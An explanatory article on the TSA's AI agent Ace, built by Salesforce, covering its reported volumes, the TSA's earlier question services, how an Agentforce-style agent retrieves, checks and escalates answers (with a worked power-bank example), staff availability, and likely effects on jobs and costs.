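# The TSA's AI agent Ace and its 100,000 traveler conversations a month

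## What was announced, and how the TSA answered travelers before

Ace is an AI agent that answers travelers' questions for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US federal agency that screens airline passengers and their bags. Salesforce, a business software company, built it and announced it on September 14, 2026. According to Salesforce, Ace handles 100,000 conversations with travelers a month and resolves 96% of inquiries without passing them to a person. Both figures therefore come from the vendor. (The TSA also uses "ACE" for an unrelated program that tests checkpoints.)

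Congress created the TSA in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, and the agency has been part of the Department of Homeland Security since 2003. Most people encounter the TSA at airport checkpoints, but it also runs a large service that answers travelers' questions. Travelers ask whether they can bring a particular item, which identity documents count under REAL ID (the federal standard for driver's licenses and state ID cards), or how to get help at screening because of a disability. They also complain, file claims and ask about PreCheck, the TSA's program for faster screening. Many of these questions are minor, but a traveler who gets a wrong answer may find out only at the checkpoint, shortly before a flight.

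A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces a reply word by word. An AI agent is software in which a language model interprets a request, chooses steps such as looking up a document, and then replies or acts. A retailer's agent might find an order and issue a refund, while the tasks reported for Ace are limited to answering questions and transferring travelers to staff.

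### The announcement and its coverage

Salesforce titled its press release "New AI Agent Ace Helps the TSA Support Travelers as They Navigate Airport ...". Targeted News Service, a Washington wire that redistributes press releases, carried it the same day. Salesforce opened by saying that nearly 3 million airline passengers a day need to know what to expect at security and how to prepare.

Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, began in San Francisco the next day and ran until September 17. CX Today's *A Guide to Dreamforce 2026*, a preview for people who run customer service, set out what Salesforce had to prove there. Many customers still repeat an account number to a chatbot and then reach an adviser who cannot see the conversation, and much of the audience had "heard the AI pitch before". A federal agency with millions of customers and a 96% resolution rate is a good example to show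 that audience. The timing suggests that Salesforce wanted to reach them with the figures, but it has no bearing on whether the figures are right.

The trade press covered the story quickly. Mike Moore's *Salesforce has built the TSA a new AI agent* (2026) appeared on the technology site TechRadar on September 16. Christian Robles's *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month* (2026) appeared the same day in Nextgov/FCW and Government Executive, sister publications about the federal government. Robles's headline gave the 100,000 figure without attribution, while the summary line below it attributed the 96% figure to Salesforce. On September 30, Salesforce added TechRadar's headline to its list of public-sector news. As of December 1, that list had no newer item about Ace.

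*運輸安全管理局導入AI助理Ace 每月處理十萬旅客詢問* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (SunMedia), gives more detail. It is a Chinese-language summary of a report by MeriTalk, an American outlet that covers government technology. Because it is a translated summary, it is better evidence for the outline of the project than for exact wording.

According to that account, Ace was already working during the summer travel peak, some weeks or months before Salesforce announced it. 商傳媒 doesn't say when Ace launched or what dates the two figures cover. Americans fly most in summer, so if the 100,000 comes from July or August, a yearly total based on it will probably be too high. Even an average since launch may cover only a few months of use.

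The sample topics are carrying liquids and taking medical devices through screening. More complicated cases go to staff. 商傳媒 also reports a projection that Ace will save the TSA about $11 million in labor costs over three years. It differs from the American coverage in saying that Ace resolves 96% of *routine* questions, while Robles reports 96% of traveler inquiries. A 96% rate is much easier to reach if the hard cases have already been excluded.

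The only TSA official in the account is Niki French, a customer experience manager in the office that handles civil rights, the ombudsman's work and traveler engagement. In 商傳媒's paraphrase, she said that about 3 million people pass through US airports each day and argued that simple questions should not get in the way of a smooth trip. She added that travelers who get quick and precise information before they reach the checkpoint take pressure off the staff there. Her remarks show that the TSA supports the project, but they include no error rate and no conversation count from the agency itself.

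商傳媒 does not say how travelers reach Ace, which languages it works in, or which language model it uses. The channel affects who uses Ace, since a chat window on tsa.gov draws people who are already looking at the TSA's rules, while a text-message service draws people standing in line with a phone. The article also leaves open whether Ace works in Spanish, as the TSA's earlier assistant did.

商傳媒 names the developer as Salesforce Public Sector Solutions, the company's product line for government agencies, so the original probably described Ace as built with that product. Ace runs on Salesforce Government Cloud, which is authorized under FedRAMP, the federal program that vets the security of cloud services. 商傳媒 does not mention Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building and running AI agents. Salesforce (2025) called Agentforce its "AI agent platform" when it announced a rollout at the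 Department of Transportation, where the software was to handle routine tasks and offer the public support around the clock. That announcement did not concern the TSA, which belongs to a different department, but Agentforce is what Salesforce sells for this kind of job, so Ace very likely runs on it. This is an inference, as is anything about Ace that rests only on how Agentforce works.

### AskTSA and the Contact Center

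The TSA had been answering questions online for about a decade by then. By 2016 travelers could write to AskTSA, its social media question service, on Twitter and Facebook Messenger, and employees wrote back. *Airport Security Screening and Passenger Support Services*, a Partnership for Public Service profile from around 2020, reported that customers appreciated AskTSA's answers and that satisfaction with the agency's website had risen as the information on it became clearer. Many of them still called the agency, evidently because they wanted someone to confirm how the rules applied to them.

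The TSA added an automated English-language assistant to AskTSA in November 2019 and a Spanish version in September 2021. AskTSA received more than 1 million questions in fiscal 2021, which ended that month. The TSA later added text messaging, where travelers start from a menu of topics.

A menu differs from an AI agent, even if both look like a chat on a phone. With a menu, the traveler chooses a topic, so the software has to interpret very little. Commercial chatbots in 2019 mostly worked in a related way, matching each message to the nearest item in a set of prewritten answers, and the AskTSA assistant was probably of that type. Such a system can pick the wrong answer, but it sends only sentences that someone wrote in advance. A language model composes its replies, so it can respond to questions nobody foresaw, but it can also produce sentences nobody at the TSA has approved.

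The older service is the TSA Contact Center, which the agency runs with a contractor to answer phone calls and email. TSA Cares is a helpline for travelers with disabilities or medical conditions. Both are open every day of the year and offer automated information in 12 languages, so the TSA's phone lines were partly automated well before Ace. The TSA presented AskTSA and TSA Cares together at the 55th annual convention of the Global Business Travel Association in Atlanta, as parts of an effort to improve passengers' experience before a trip, at the checkpoint and afterwards.

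Until then, the automated assistant was available only on social media and by text message. In its 2024 customer service plan, the TSA said it would add live chat and a 24-hour virtual assistant to its website, which it described as a new contact channel. The agency drew up the plan under a December 2021 executive order that directed federal agencies to improve their service to the public.

Before Ace, the TSA also reorganized its internal work by introducing two applications, according to 商傳媒. The Customer Service Managers App brings together questions that arrive by email, telephone and social media. The TSA Cares App supports help for travelers with disabilities or particular medical needs. Ace now answers using guidance from the central database that these applications built up. By this account, Ace is the latest part of a longer modernization program, and the quality of its answers depends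 partly on records that the TSA began collecting for its staff.

It is unclear whether Ace replaces the AskTSA assistant or runs beside it, and 商傳媒 does not say. Ace could be the website assistant from the 2024 plan, delivered two years later. It could equally have taken over the AskTSA assistant's conversations, or it could be doing both.

### How the volumes compare

Around 2023, the TSA reported 2.1 million contacts a year on social media. It has described the Contact Center's volume as both "almost" and "more than" 2 million contacts a year, which brings the total to roughly 4.1 million. At 100,000 conversations a month, Ace would handle 1.2 million a year, a little under 30% of that total.

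AskTSA received more than 1 million questions in fiscal 2021, or over 83,000 a month, during a pandemic year when far fewer people were flying. That figure is not directly comparable with Ace's, because one conversation can contain several questions, and a traveler who writes on social media and then phones may count as two contacts. Even so, Ace's reported traffic is similar in scale to what the TSA's online service received five years earlier. If Ace took over the older assistant's users, that assistant might have handled most of the 100,000 monthly conversations. If Ace runs alongside it, the conversations may be about questions that travelers would otherwise have phoned in or not asked.

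Ace's 100,000 conversations a month are few compared with the number of people flying. Nearly 3 million passengers fly each day, or close to 90 million a month, so there is about one Ace conversation for every 900 passengers.

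## How the agent turns a question into an answer

There is little public information about how Ace works internally. On this, 商傳媒 reports only that guidance comes from a central TSA database and that complicated cases go to staff. The best guide to the steps in between is Salesforce's general documentation for Agentforce, which Ace very likely runs on.

A change of product name makes that inference a little stronger. 商傳媒 credits Ace to Salesforce Public Sector Solutions, which Salesforce called "Agentforce Public Sector (formerly Public Sector Solutions)" in its 2025 announcement about the Department of Transportation. This isn't proof, because the department also used the product for online complaint forms, which don't need an AI agent.

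It is unclear which language model writes Ace's replies. Salesforce lets Agentforce customers choose among models from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though government customers probably have fewer options. The TSA's own settings, such as the subjects it permits and the documents it has approved, are also largely unknown. The steps below therefore describe how Agentforce works in general, and Ace may differ in the details.

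### An example question and its correct answer

Suppose a traveler asks, "Can I pack a 20,000 mAh power bank?" This example is an illustration, not an Ace transcript.

A power bank is a portable battery for charging phones and other devices. Most contain lithium-ion cells, which can overheat and catch fire. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety, requires passengers to keep power banks in their carry-on bags because a flight crew can reach a fire in the cabin much more easily than one in the hold. The TSA's "What Can I Bring?" list also allows power banks in carry-on bags but not in checked bags.

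Spare batteries also have a size limit, measured in watt-hours, a unit of stored energy. Passengers can bring a spare battery of up to 100 watt-hours without the airline's approval. They need approval for batteries of 101 to 160 watt-hours and can bring at most two of them. Larger batteries can't go in any passenger baggage.

Manufacturers usually advertise power banks in milliamp-hours (mAh), which measure electric charge, so the traveler's number can't be compared directly with the limit. To convert it, divide by 1,000 and multiply by the voltage of the battery cells, which is usually 3.7 volts:

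20,000 mAh ÷ 1,000 × 3.7 V = 74 Wh

That is well under 100. It is easy to pick the wrong voltage, however. A standard USB port supplies 5 volts, and using that number gives 100 watt-hours, right at the limit. The same conversion for some other common sizes, using 3.7 volts, gives these results:

| Capacity on the label | Stored energy | Federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 mAh | 37 Wh | Carry-on only |
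| 20,000 mAh | 74 Wh | Carry-on only |
| 26,800 mAh | 99 Wh | Carry-on only |
| 30,000 mAh | 111 Wh | Carry-on only, with the airline's approval |
| 50,000 mAh | 185 Wh | Neither bag |

The correct answer is yes in a carry-on bag and no in a checked one. Because "pack" could mean either, a plain "yes" might lead the traveler to put the power bank in a checked suitcase. A fuller reply would add that travelers must take the power bank out if the airline checks their carry-on bag at the gate. It might also suggest asking the airline, since airlines can set stricter rules. In May 2025, for example, Southwest began requiring passengers to keep power banks in plain sight while using them.

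So even a short question about a common item involves two bags, a unit conversion and more than one organization's rules. The TSA was considering AI for this kind of problem almost two years before Salesforce announced Ace. In an interview for *TSA's 'crawl, walk, run' approach to AI* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024), the agency's chief AI officer, Gilkeson, discussed how generative AI might help travelers find and understand its policies. At the time, the TSA was mostly training its staff and testing tools.

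### Receiving and sorting the message

The software starts with the traveler's message and anything the traveler wrote earlier in the same conversation. The earlier messages matter because people ask questions like "what about two of them?", which make no sense alone.

Travelers may well send their questions by text. According to Newsroom America's *TSA Braces for 17.6 Million Thanksgiving Travelers, Warns of Record Sunday* (2026), the TSA told holiday travelers they could text AskTSA at 275-872, with a virtual assistant available at all hours and live help from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. Eastern time. The notice didn't name the assistant, so it could be Ace or the older AskTSA assistant.

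People often split a question across two texts, and an agent that replies too quickly will answer only the first half. Some travelers will send a photo of a power bank's label, which the agent can't use if it can only read text.

Agentforce then sorts the message by subject. Whoever sets up the agent lists the subjects it can handle, which Salesforce's documentation has called "topics". Each subject has a description of the messages that belong to it, instructions, and a set of actions, such as searching a collection of documents. The platform sends the traveler's message and these descriptions to the language model, which picks the closest match. The power-bank question would probably match a subject like "items travelers can bring".

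After that, the model uses only the instructions and actions for that subject. It is more likely to follow a short set of instructions than a long one, and a question about batteries can't start the procedure for filing a complaint. But if the model picks the wrong subject, it may not be able to access the right documents. For instance, a question about spare batteries for a portable oxygen concentrator is about both batteries and medical equipment. An agent that files it under batteries could miss the TSA's advice for people who need help at screening.

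A traveler might ask about something outside the permitted subjects, such as whether a flight is on time, which is a question for the airline. The agent should then explain what it can help with instead of guessing. Agencies can also forbid certain kinds of answer. Salesforce's *Agentic government*, a guide for public agencies, gives "Refrain from legal or medical advice" as a sample restriction.

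That restriction would be hard for the TSA to apply. A traveler with an insulin pump is likely to ask at once whether it can go through the checkpoint, which is a question about screening rules, and whether the scanner could damage it, which is closer to medical advice. Too broad a restriction will make the agent refuse questions that the TSA answers every day, but with too narrow a restriction, the agent may give advice that should come from a doctor or the pump's manufacturer.

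### Finding the right passages

Retrieval means finding passages in an approved set of documents and giving them to the language model to answer from. Without it, the model would rely on what it learned in training, which could include old TSA rules, other countries' rules and mistaken posts on travel forums.

Reagan National Airport, near Washington, uses a simple version for its own chatbot, which is unrelated to Ace. The airport's *Why we built a Chatbot powered by AI* explains that the chatbot looks for relevant content only on the airport's website. If it finds some, an AI program uses it to write a short reply. The airport warns that the information may be incomplete or out of date, and asks people to check it against the website.

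Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts each document into passages, often a few hundred words or less, and runs each passage through an embedding model, a program that turns text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the numbers for "portable charger" and "power bank" will be close even though the phrases share no words. The software then stores each list in an index with its passage.

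The same embedding model also turns each incoming question into a list of numbers, and the software looks for the passages whose numbers are closest. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the power-bank question becomes (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), a passage about spare batteries is (0.8, 0.5, 0.2), and a passage about liquids is (0.1, 0.2, 0.9).

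A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. To compute it, the software would multiply the two lists number by number, add up the results, and divide by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). For the question and the battery passage, the sum is 0.72 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.94. Dividing by the lengths, 0.99 and 0.96, gives about 0.98. The liquids passage scores only about 0.28. The maximum is 1, so the battery passage is a very close match, and the software would pass it to the model along with a few other high-scoring passages.

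Agentforce can combine this method with a keyword search. Keywords work better for exact names and codes, such as a form number, while embeddings work better when travelers and officials use different words for the same thing. The language model can also write the search query. If the traveler follows up with "what about a 30,000 one?", the model can search for "30,000 mAh power bank".

For the example question, the search has to find two facts: power banks must go in carry-on bags, and the limit without airline approval is 100 watt-hours. These facts may be in different places, since the TSA's list has separate entries for power banks and for lithium batteries of different sizes, and the FAA has its own battery guidance. A search that finds only the power-bank entry could miss the size limit. The agent could still correctly say that the power bank belongs in a carry-on bag, but it would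 have no approved basis for saying that this one is within the limit.

The most dangerous retrieval errors involve passages that look right. The FAA allows passengers to check a laptop with its battery installed if they switch it off completely and protect it from damage. They can't check a power bank, because it counts as a spare battery. Passages about installed and spare batteries share many words, so their embeddings will be close, even though passengers can check only the installed ones. Embeddings capture a passage's topic much better than whether it permits or forbids something.

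The way the software splits documents into passages also affects the answer. If "with airline approval" ends up in one passage and "101 to 160 watt-hours" in the next, the model could get only half of the rule. Splitting a table can likewise separate numbers from the column headings that explain them. Developers often reduce these errors by letting passages overlap or attaching the page title to each one.

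Ace can only retrieve what is in its database, and it is unclear whether that includes the FAA's guidance or only the TSA's own. The two apps that preceded Ace helped TSA staff deal with travelers' questions, so the database may contain notes for employees as well as public web pages. Staff guidance can be more practical than a web page. But employees know which parts are for internal use, and someone would have to mark or remove those parts before an AI agent could safely use the guidance.

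An agent also can't answer questions about current conditions from documents alone. Salesforce says the Agentforce agent at London's Heathrow Airport uses live data and flight statuses as well as a knowledge base, so it can tell passengers the current wait at security. 商傳媒 doesn't mention live data for Ace. If Ace has none, it could explain how early to arrive but not how long the line is now.

### Writing and checking the reply

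The language model now receives the instructions for the subject, the conversation so far and the retrieved passages, and writes a draft from them. Having the passages makes the model much more likely to write a draft that agrees with them, but doesn't guarantee it. The model can still mix in something from its training, or leave out an exception to make the reply shorter.

The facts in the power-bank reply come from several places. The traveler supplied the 20,000 mAh capacity. The carry-on rule and the 100 watt-hour limit should come from the passages. The 3.7-volt figure could come from a passage or the model's general knowledge, since it is the standard voltage for this type of battery and not a TSA rule. The model has to calculate the 74 watt-hours and compare that with the limit.

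Current language models do this kind of arithmetic easily, and the agent's designers could give it a small calculator so that the model only has to supply the numbers. A bigger risk is a wrong input, such as 5 volts, or "2000 mAh" when the traveler left out a zero.

A good draft would answer the question and include the warning about checked bags, for example: "Yes, but only in your carry-on bag, not in checked luggage. Your power bank holds about 74 watt-hours, which is under the 100 watt-hour limit." A more careful draft would add "if its cells are 3.7 volts" or suggest checking the label, since many power banks have the watt-hours printed on them.

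If the passages aren't enough, the model can search again before it replies. Here it might first find the carry-on rule, which refers to a size limit, and then look up the limit. Salesforce calls the part of Agentforce that manages this loop the Atlas Reasoning Engine. The extra searches help with complicated questions, but they take time, and each one can introduce an error.

Agentforce can check a reply before sending it. According to Salesforce's documentation, one check is whether the draft is grounded, meaning that the instructions or the retrieved information support it. If it isn't, the agent can try again, and if that also fails, it sends a standard message saying it can't help. Salesforce also has a set of protections called the Trust Layer, which it says keeps AI interactions private and protects the department's data in an Agentforce project at the Texas Department of Public Safety.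 Those protections are separate from checking whether a reply is correct.

A grounding check would catch a draft that gave a limit of 200 watt-hours when the limit in the passage is 100, but not an error that comes from the passage itself. If the search returned the rule for laptops instead of the one for power banks, a reply that allowed the power bank in a checked bag would match its source and could pass.

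The check can also reject good replies. The model calculated the number 74, so it probably doesn't appear in any TSA or FAA passage, and a strict check could reject it as unsupported. A looser check that accepts calculations might also accept a wrong one. Another language model often does this check, and it can make mistakes too.

### Following up, closing or escalating

The agent can ask for more information before it answers. If the traveler had written "Can I bring my big power bank?", the agent would need to know the capacity, so it would make sense to ask for the number on the label. The original question doesn't need a follow-up. "Pack" could mean in a carry-on or a checked bag, but covering both takes only a few extra words and saves the traveler a message.

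Asking too many follow-up questions will annoy people, especially if they are standing in line, but with too few the agent can confidently answer the wrong question. A designer can require the agent to ask for certain details on certain subjects, such as the capacity of a battery, and leave the rest to the model.

If the traveler asks something else after the reply, the process starts again from the sorting step. More often the traveler stops writing, and the software closes the conversation after a while. The agent could ask "Did that answer your question?" before closing, but many people won't reply to that either.

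An agent can escalate a conversation, or pass it to a human employee, because the traveler asks for a person, the subject requires one, or the agent has failed to find an answer. Salesforce says that at the Texas Department of Public Safety, Agentforce transfers a conversation only when it meets two set conditions. This prevents unnecessary transfers and long waits, but if the conditions are too strict, some people who need help will be stuck with the software. A transfer also requires an available employee, and the AskTSA text line has no live staff at night.

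Some agents can do more than answer questions. Salesforce's *Southwest Airlines® gives every traveler always-on service with Agentforce* (2026) describes an agent that also helps with flight changes and transfers people to staff. An agent that helps to change bookings has to know who the customer is and can do damage if it makes a mistake. The traveler in the example needs only a rule and a calculation, which Ace can provide without a name or a booking.

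### Fixed rules and Agent Script

In the steps so far, the language model makes most of the choices: which subject fits, what to search for, whether to ask a question, and what to write. This makes an agent flexible but not completely predictable. It might follow an instruction like "always mention checked bags" in nearly every conversation but miss it in one.

Vivint, an American home security company, had this problem with Agentforce. According to a December 2025 report in The Information, a technology news outlet, Vivint had told its agent to send customers a satisfaction survey after each conversation, but the agent sometimes didn't. Vivint and Salesforce fixed this by having ordinary software trigger the survey instead of the model.

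Salesforce's more general solution is Agent Script, a language for programming agents that it announced in October 2025. A script can combine fixed rules, which the software carries out exactly as written, with ordinary sentences that the language model has some freedom in how it follows. Salesforce calls this combination "hybrid reasoning". A rule might run an action or move to another subject if a condition is true. A script can also store facts from the conversation, such as a battery's capacity, and block an action until a condition is met.

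For power banks, the fixed part might look like this. It is plain English, not real Agent Script code:

```
If the capacity is missing, ask for it.
Watt-hours = capacity in mAh ÷ 1,000 × 3.7
If watt-hours are 100 or less: carry-on only.
If watt-hours are over 100 and up to 160: carry-on only,
    and the airline must approve.
If watt-hours are over 160: do not bring it.
In every case: never in a checked bag.
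```

The language model would still extract the capacity from the traveler's message, whether it was written as "20,000 mAh", "20000mah" or "20k". The rules would then do the arithmetic and determine the outcome, so the same capacity would always lead to the same outcome. Finally, the model would turn that outcome into a friendly reply.

If the model writes the final reply, however, it could still leave out the warning about checked bags. Guaranteeing the warning would take another step, such as having the software add a fixed sentence to the end of the reply or check for the warning before sending it.

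Fixed rules make the most sense where a mistake would have serious consequences and the correct procedure is clear, as with guns. Passengers can fly with an unloaded gun in a checked bag if they lock it in a hard-sided case and declare it to the airline. Bringing one to the checkpoint can lead to arrest and a fine of more than $10,000. An agency could have the agent send an approved text, word for word, whenever someone asks about guns, rather than let a language model paraphrase the rule thousands of times.

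The TSA might also want a person to handle every message from a traveler who reports discrimination at a checkpoint or needs help because of a disability, even when the model's confidence in its own reply is high. A fixed rule can guarantee the transfer, but only once the software has recognized what the message is about. That recognition usually depends on the language model, so an unusual or unclear message can fail to trigger the rule.

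Rules also take work to write and maintain. The TSA's list covers hundreds of items, and travelers ask about many more. Writing a script for every kind of food, tool and sports gear would mean rebuilding the old chatbot at much greater length. Scripts could also become outdated. If regulators changed the 100 watt-hour limit, the TSA might update its web page but forget the script, and the agent would keep applying the old limit.

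It is unclear whether Ace uses Agent Script. Salesforce announced the language well before the summer of 2026, when Ace was already answering travelers, so Ace could be using it. But new features often reach Salesforce's government customers later than its commercial ones. The TSA could also get much of the same effect with older Agentforce tools, which let designers connect fixed procedures to an agent.

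### The same question put to a menu

The older AskTSA assistant would handle the power-bank question with a menu. A traveler who texts it starts by choosing a topic, perhaps one about what to bring. The assistant might then offer categories or ask for the name of the item. When the traveler gets to power banks, it sends a prepared answer, probably something like "Power banks must go in carry-on bags. Batteries over 100 watt-hours need airline approval."

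That answer is correct and includes the most important warning, but it leaves out whether a 20,000 mAh power bank is over 100 watt-hours. Travelers who know the formula can work it out, but others will have to search the web or ask a person. An AI agent can do the calculation with the number in the question and give the result.

If the traveler then asks about a 30,000 mAh power bank, the menu leads to the same prepared text, but an AI agent should notice that 111 watt-hours is over the limit and tell the traveler to contact the airline. It can also answer a message like "flying tomorrow with my camera, two spare batteries and a big charger, what goes where?" The traveler would have to go through the menu several times to get the same answers.

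The menu is better in other ways. A TSA employee can read every answer it might send, correct a mistake once, and know that everyone will see the new version. If an item isn't on the menu, the traveler can see that immediately, while an AI agent might retrieve the rule for something similar and give a fluent, wrong answer.

The TSA can combine prepared and generated answers. An agent built with Agentforce could send prepared answers to questions about guns, calculate a battery's watt-hours with a fixed rule, and use the language model to write replies about snow globes and birthday cakes.

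## How a conversation passes to staff, and what that means for jobs and cost

商傳媒 doesn't say what makes a case complicated enough for Ace to pass it to staff, or whether those staff work for AskTSA, the Contact Center or TSA Cares. Agentforce's general design and the TSA's older services give some idea of how a transfer probably works.

### What triggers a transfer

The simplest trigger for a transfer to staff is a request for a person. On Salesforce's own help site, typing a phrase like "talk with human" transfers the customer immediately, and 5 to 8% of conversations go to live support, according to *The Agentic AI Revolution in Customer Service*. That is a blog post by the consultancy Tectonic, so these details are less reliable than Salesforce's documentation.

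A list of phrases is quick and predictable, but it can transfer conversations by mistake. A rule that looks for the word "agent" would transfer "Will an agent open my bag?", which is a question about screening. A language model can usually distinguish such a question from a request for staff, although it might miss an indirect request such as "this isn't helping".

Other conversations need an employee because of their subject. An agent that works from documents can explain how to request help at a checkpoint, but it can't arrange that help unless it is connected to the system that does. A lost laptop or a missing PreCheck mark on a boarding pass also requires someone to look up a record. People also contact the TSA to report suspicious activity, and an agent should give them an emergency number at once instead of putting them in a queue.

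The last common trigger is repeated failure. A designer might have the agent transfer a conversation after two unsuccessful searches, or when the traveler asks the same thing a third time. This works only if the software can detect the failure. If the agent finds the rule for laptops and applies it to a power bank, the search will look successful, and the conversation will end normally unless the traveler objects.

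Transfers also show designers where an agent is weak. Salesforce says Southwest Airlines tracks escalation patterns and uses them to refine its agent's instructions. If Ace kept transferring questions about breast milk, for example, the TSA could check whether its database lacked a clear page on the subject.

### What the employee receives

In Agentforce, a transfer puts the conversation in a queue, and the software assigns it to an available employee, who can read what the traveler and the AI agent have written. Travelers shouldn't have to repeat themselves if the TSA has connected Ace to the system its employees use. The TSA's Customer Service Managers App already collects questions from several channels, so Ace's transfers may arrive there.

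A language model can also write a summary for the employee. Suppose a traveler asks about batteries for an oxygen concentrator, then mentions that she is flying alone on Friday and can't stand for long. The summary "asked about medical batteries" would leave out the details that most need an employee's attention. The employee could read the whole conversation instead, which takes longer, but most of these conversations are probably short.

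How a transfer to staff works also depends on the channel. An employee can reply to a text message hours later, and the traveler will see the answer on the same phone. In a website chat, the traveler may have closed the window by then, so the agent would need to ask for an email address or phone number before the transfer.

### When no employee is on duty

In November 2026, Newsroom America listed the hours of AskTSA's live staff as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. Eastern time. A holiday notice from the TSA (2022) gave the same hours for every day, including weekends and holidays, so Ace's arrival doesn't seem to have changed the schedule. It is unclear whether Ace keeps the same hours, but if it transfers travelers to AskTSA's staff, it can do so for only 10 hours a day.

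When the older assistant can't answer a question, it saves it for staff to answer the next day, according to *The Easy Way To Get Any Question You Have For TSA Answered*, an article on the travel site Islands. Afar's *Did You Know?* similarly describes automated replies at all hours, with employees answering the remaining questions during the day. Neither article mentions Ace.

Telephone staff work longer hours. As of April 2025, the TSA contact page listed them as available from 8 a.m. to 11 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays and from 9 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekends and holidays, so in the evening an agent could suggest a phone call instead of saving the question for the morning.

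These hours suit the East Coast best. Someone in Los Angeles who starts packing at 8:30 p.m. on a weekday has missed AskTSA's staff by five and a half hours and the telephone staff by half an hour. Both return at 5 a.m. Pacific time. If the flight leaves at 6 a.m., the traveler may already be at the checkpoint when the answer arrives.

A delay can also cause a traveler to miss out on some help. The TSA asks people with disabilities or medical conditions to call TSA Cares at least 72 hours before they travel. Someone who writes at 7 p.m. on Thursday about a flight at 8 p.m. on Sunday has 73 hours left. If no one answers until 8 a.m. on Friday, only 60 hours remain. An AI agent that recognizes the subject should give the TSA Cares number right away, whether or not staff are available to chat.

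Ordinary software can check whether the office is closed by looking at the time, so this step doesn't need a language model. The agent can then tell the traveler when staff will be back and offer to save the question. In the worst design, the agent would promise a transfer and leave the traveler waiting until morning for a reply.

### Too few experienced staff

During the day, how well a transfer works depends on the person who receives it. The TSA has published quarterly reports about its Contact Center on a U.S. Government site for customer-service data. In eight consecutive reports, covering July 2021 to June 2023, the agency wrote that its contractor had too few people to meet demand and too few who were "seasoned, knowledgeable". The TSA was overseeing the operation daily and trying to bring it to "a mature state".

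Outages also stopped the phone survey for most of June 2022, and that September the contractor accidentally deleted more than two weeks of survey data. In the quarter that included the deletion, callers' average rating of how easy the response was to understand fell from 4.4 to 3.7, apparently out of 5. It had risen to 4.5 by early 2023.

Travelers consistently rated email support lower than phone support. From April to June 2023, the email survey averaged 3.5 and the phone survey 4.6. In late 2021, emailers gave their lowest score, 2.4, to whether the response had resolved their inquiry, and the TSA concluded that its replies were polite but often didn't answer the question. Only 245 people responded to the email survey that quarter, so the exact score isn't very reliable. But email still scored lower than phone after the TSA expanded its surveying and received roughly 5,000 to 10,000 responses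 a quarter.

These results help explain why an AI agent would appeal to the TSA. The agency was struggling to find enough people who knew its rules, and its written answers, the kind Ace provides, were getting the worst scores. But the same shortage could hurt travelers whom Ace transfers to staff, because they tend to have harder questions.

It is unclear whether the contractor had solved the problem by the time Ace arrived. The government shutdowns of 2025 and 2026 could have made it worse, but little public information exists about their effect on the Contact Center. The first lapse in funding ran from October 1 to November 12, 2025, according to a procurement notice on FedOps, and a lapse at the Department of Homeland Security ran from February to April 2026, according to a notice on G2Xchange. Both notices are about a delayed real estate services contract.

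In a shutdown, a contractor can often keep working if the agency has already funded its contract, while some federal employees have to stop. An AI agent could also keep running on licenses the agency has already paid for. That would help travelers, but if the people who update its documents were furloughed, the agent might keep giving outdated guidance while conditions at airports were changing.

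### Added capacity or fewer jobs

Whether an AI agent reduces jobs depends partly on how many questions went unanswered before. *Federal Agencies Turn to AI to Transform Contact Centers at Scale* (FedTech, 2026) reports that the US Postal Service gets about 60,000 customer calls a day and could answer roughly 45,000 on a good day. Software could take the other 15,000 without reducing any current employee's work. David Colón, the Postal Service's director of enterprise customer care, said the agency had looked at AI "to build additional capacity without adding headcount".

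Tonya Slater Lowe, who directs the Department of Labor's National Contact Center, made a similar argument: "It doesn't take jobs. It complements the work." Both officials spoke at a Salesforce event about Salesforce's software, where they were unlikely to dwell on job losses. The Postal Service also began by using Agentforce to help its employees find information, which threatens their jobs less than an agent that answers customers directly.

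Salesforce's own support department is a less reassuring example. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because "I need less heads". Salesforce then said that it no longer had to replace support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of employees to other work. EMARKETER's *Salesforce proves empathy at scale beats pure automation* put the number moved at about 500, which would account for only an eighth of the reduction.

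AI may not explain all of Salesforce's 44% cut in staff. According to company figures in Fortune (2026), Agentforce handled 3 million support conversations in just over a year, but the number of cases fell by only 8%. Either the remaining employees were handling far more cases each, or Salesforce also had other reasons to cut staff.

Some employers have cut jobs too early. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it was cutting 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an automated voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union said call volumes were rising and staff were working overtime. The bank reversed the decision in August and apologized.

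AI can also make support staff better at their jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond measured this in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), using data from 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. The company gave employees an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and employees decided whether to use them.

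Employees resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant. The gain was about 30% for the least skilled and least experienced employees. The best employees became only slightly faster, and their quality fell a little. Employees with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The company introduced the assistant in 2020 and 2021, so it was far weaker than current models.

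The TSA described a similar problem, a shortage of experienced people. But the study tested an assistant for employees, while Ace talks to travelers. If Ace answers most of the easy questions, new employees will start with the hard ones and get less practice. The TSA could give its staff an assistant that uses the same database. This would probably help them with the conversations Ace passes on, which would number about 4,000 a month if the 96% rate applies to all 100,000.

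Neither the TSA nor Salesforce has published a figure for jobs cut, moved or added because of Ace. The closest figure is a projected saving of $11 million in labor costs over three years. This is somewhat at odds with the Postal Service's account of added capacity, because answering more questions with the same staff doesn't reduce an agency's labor costs. A projection could, however, count the wages of people the agency would otherwise have had to hire.

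HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, estimates that the Contact Center's contract takes an average of 58 full-time staff and lists Williamsburg, Kentucky, as the place of performance. The projected saving is about $3.7 million a year, or $63,000 for each of the 58. A call-center employee might cost roughly that much in pay and benefits. If so, the saving would equal the cost of the entire workforce.

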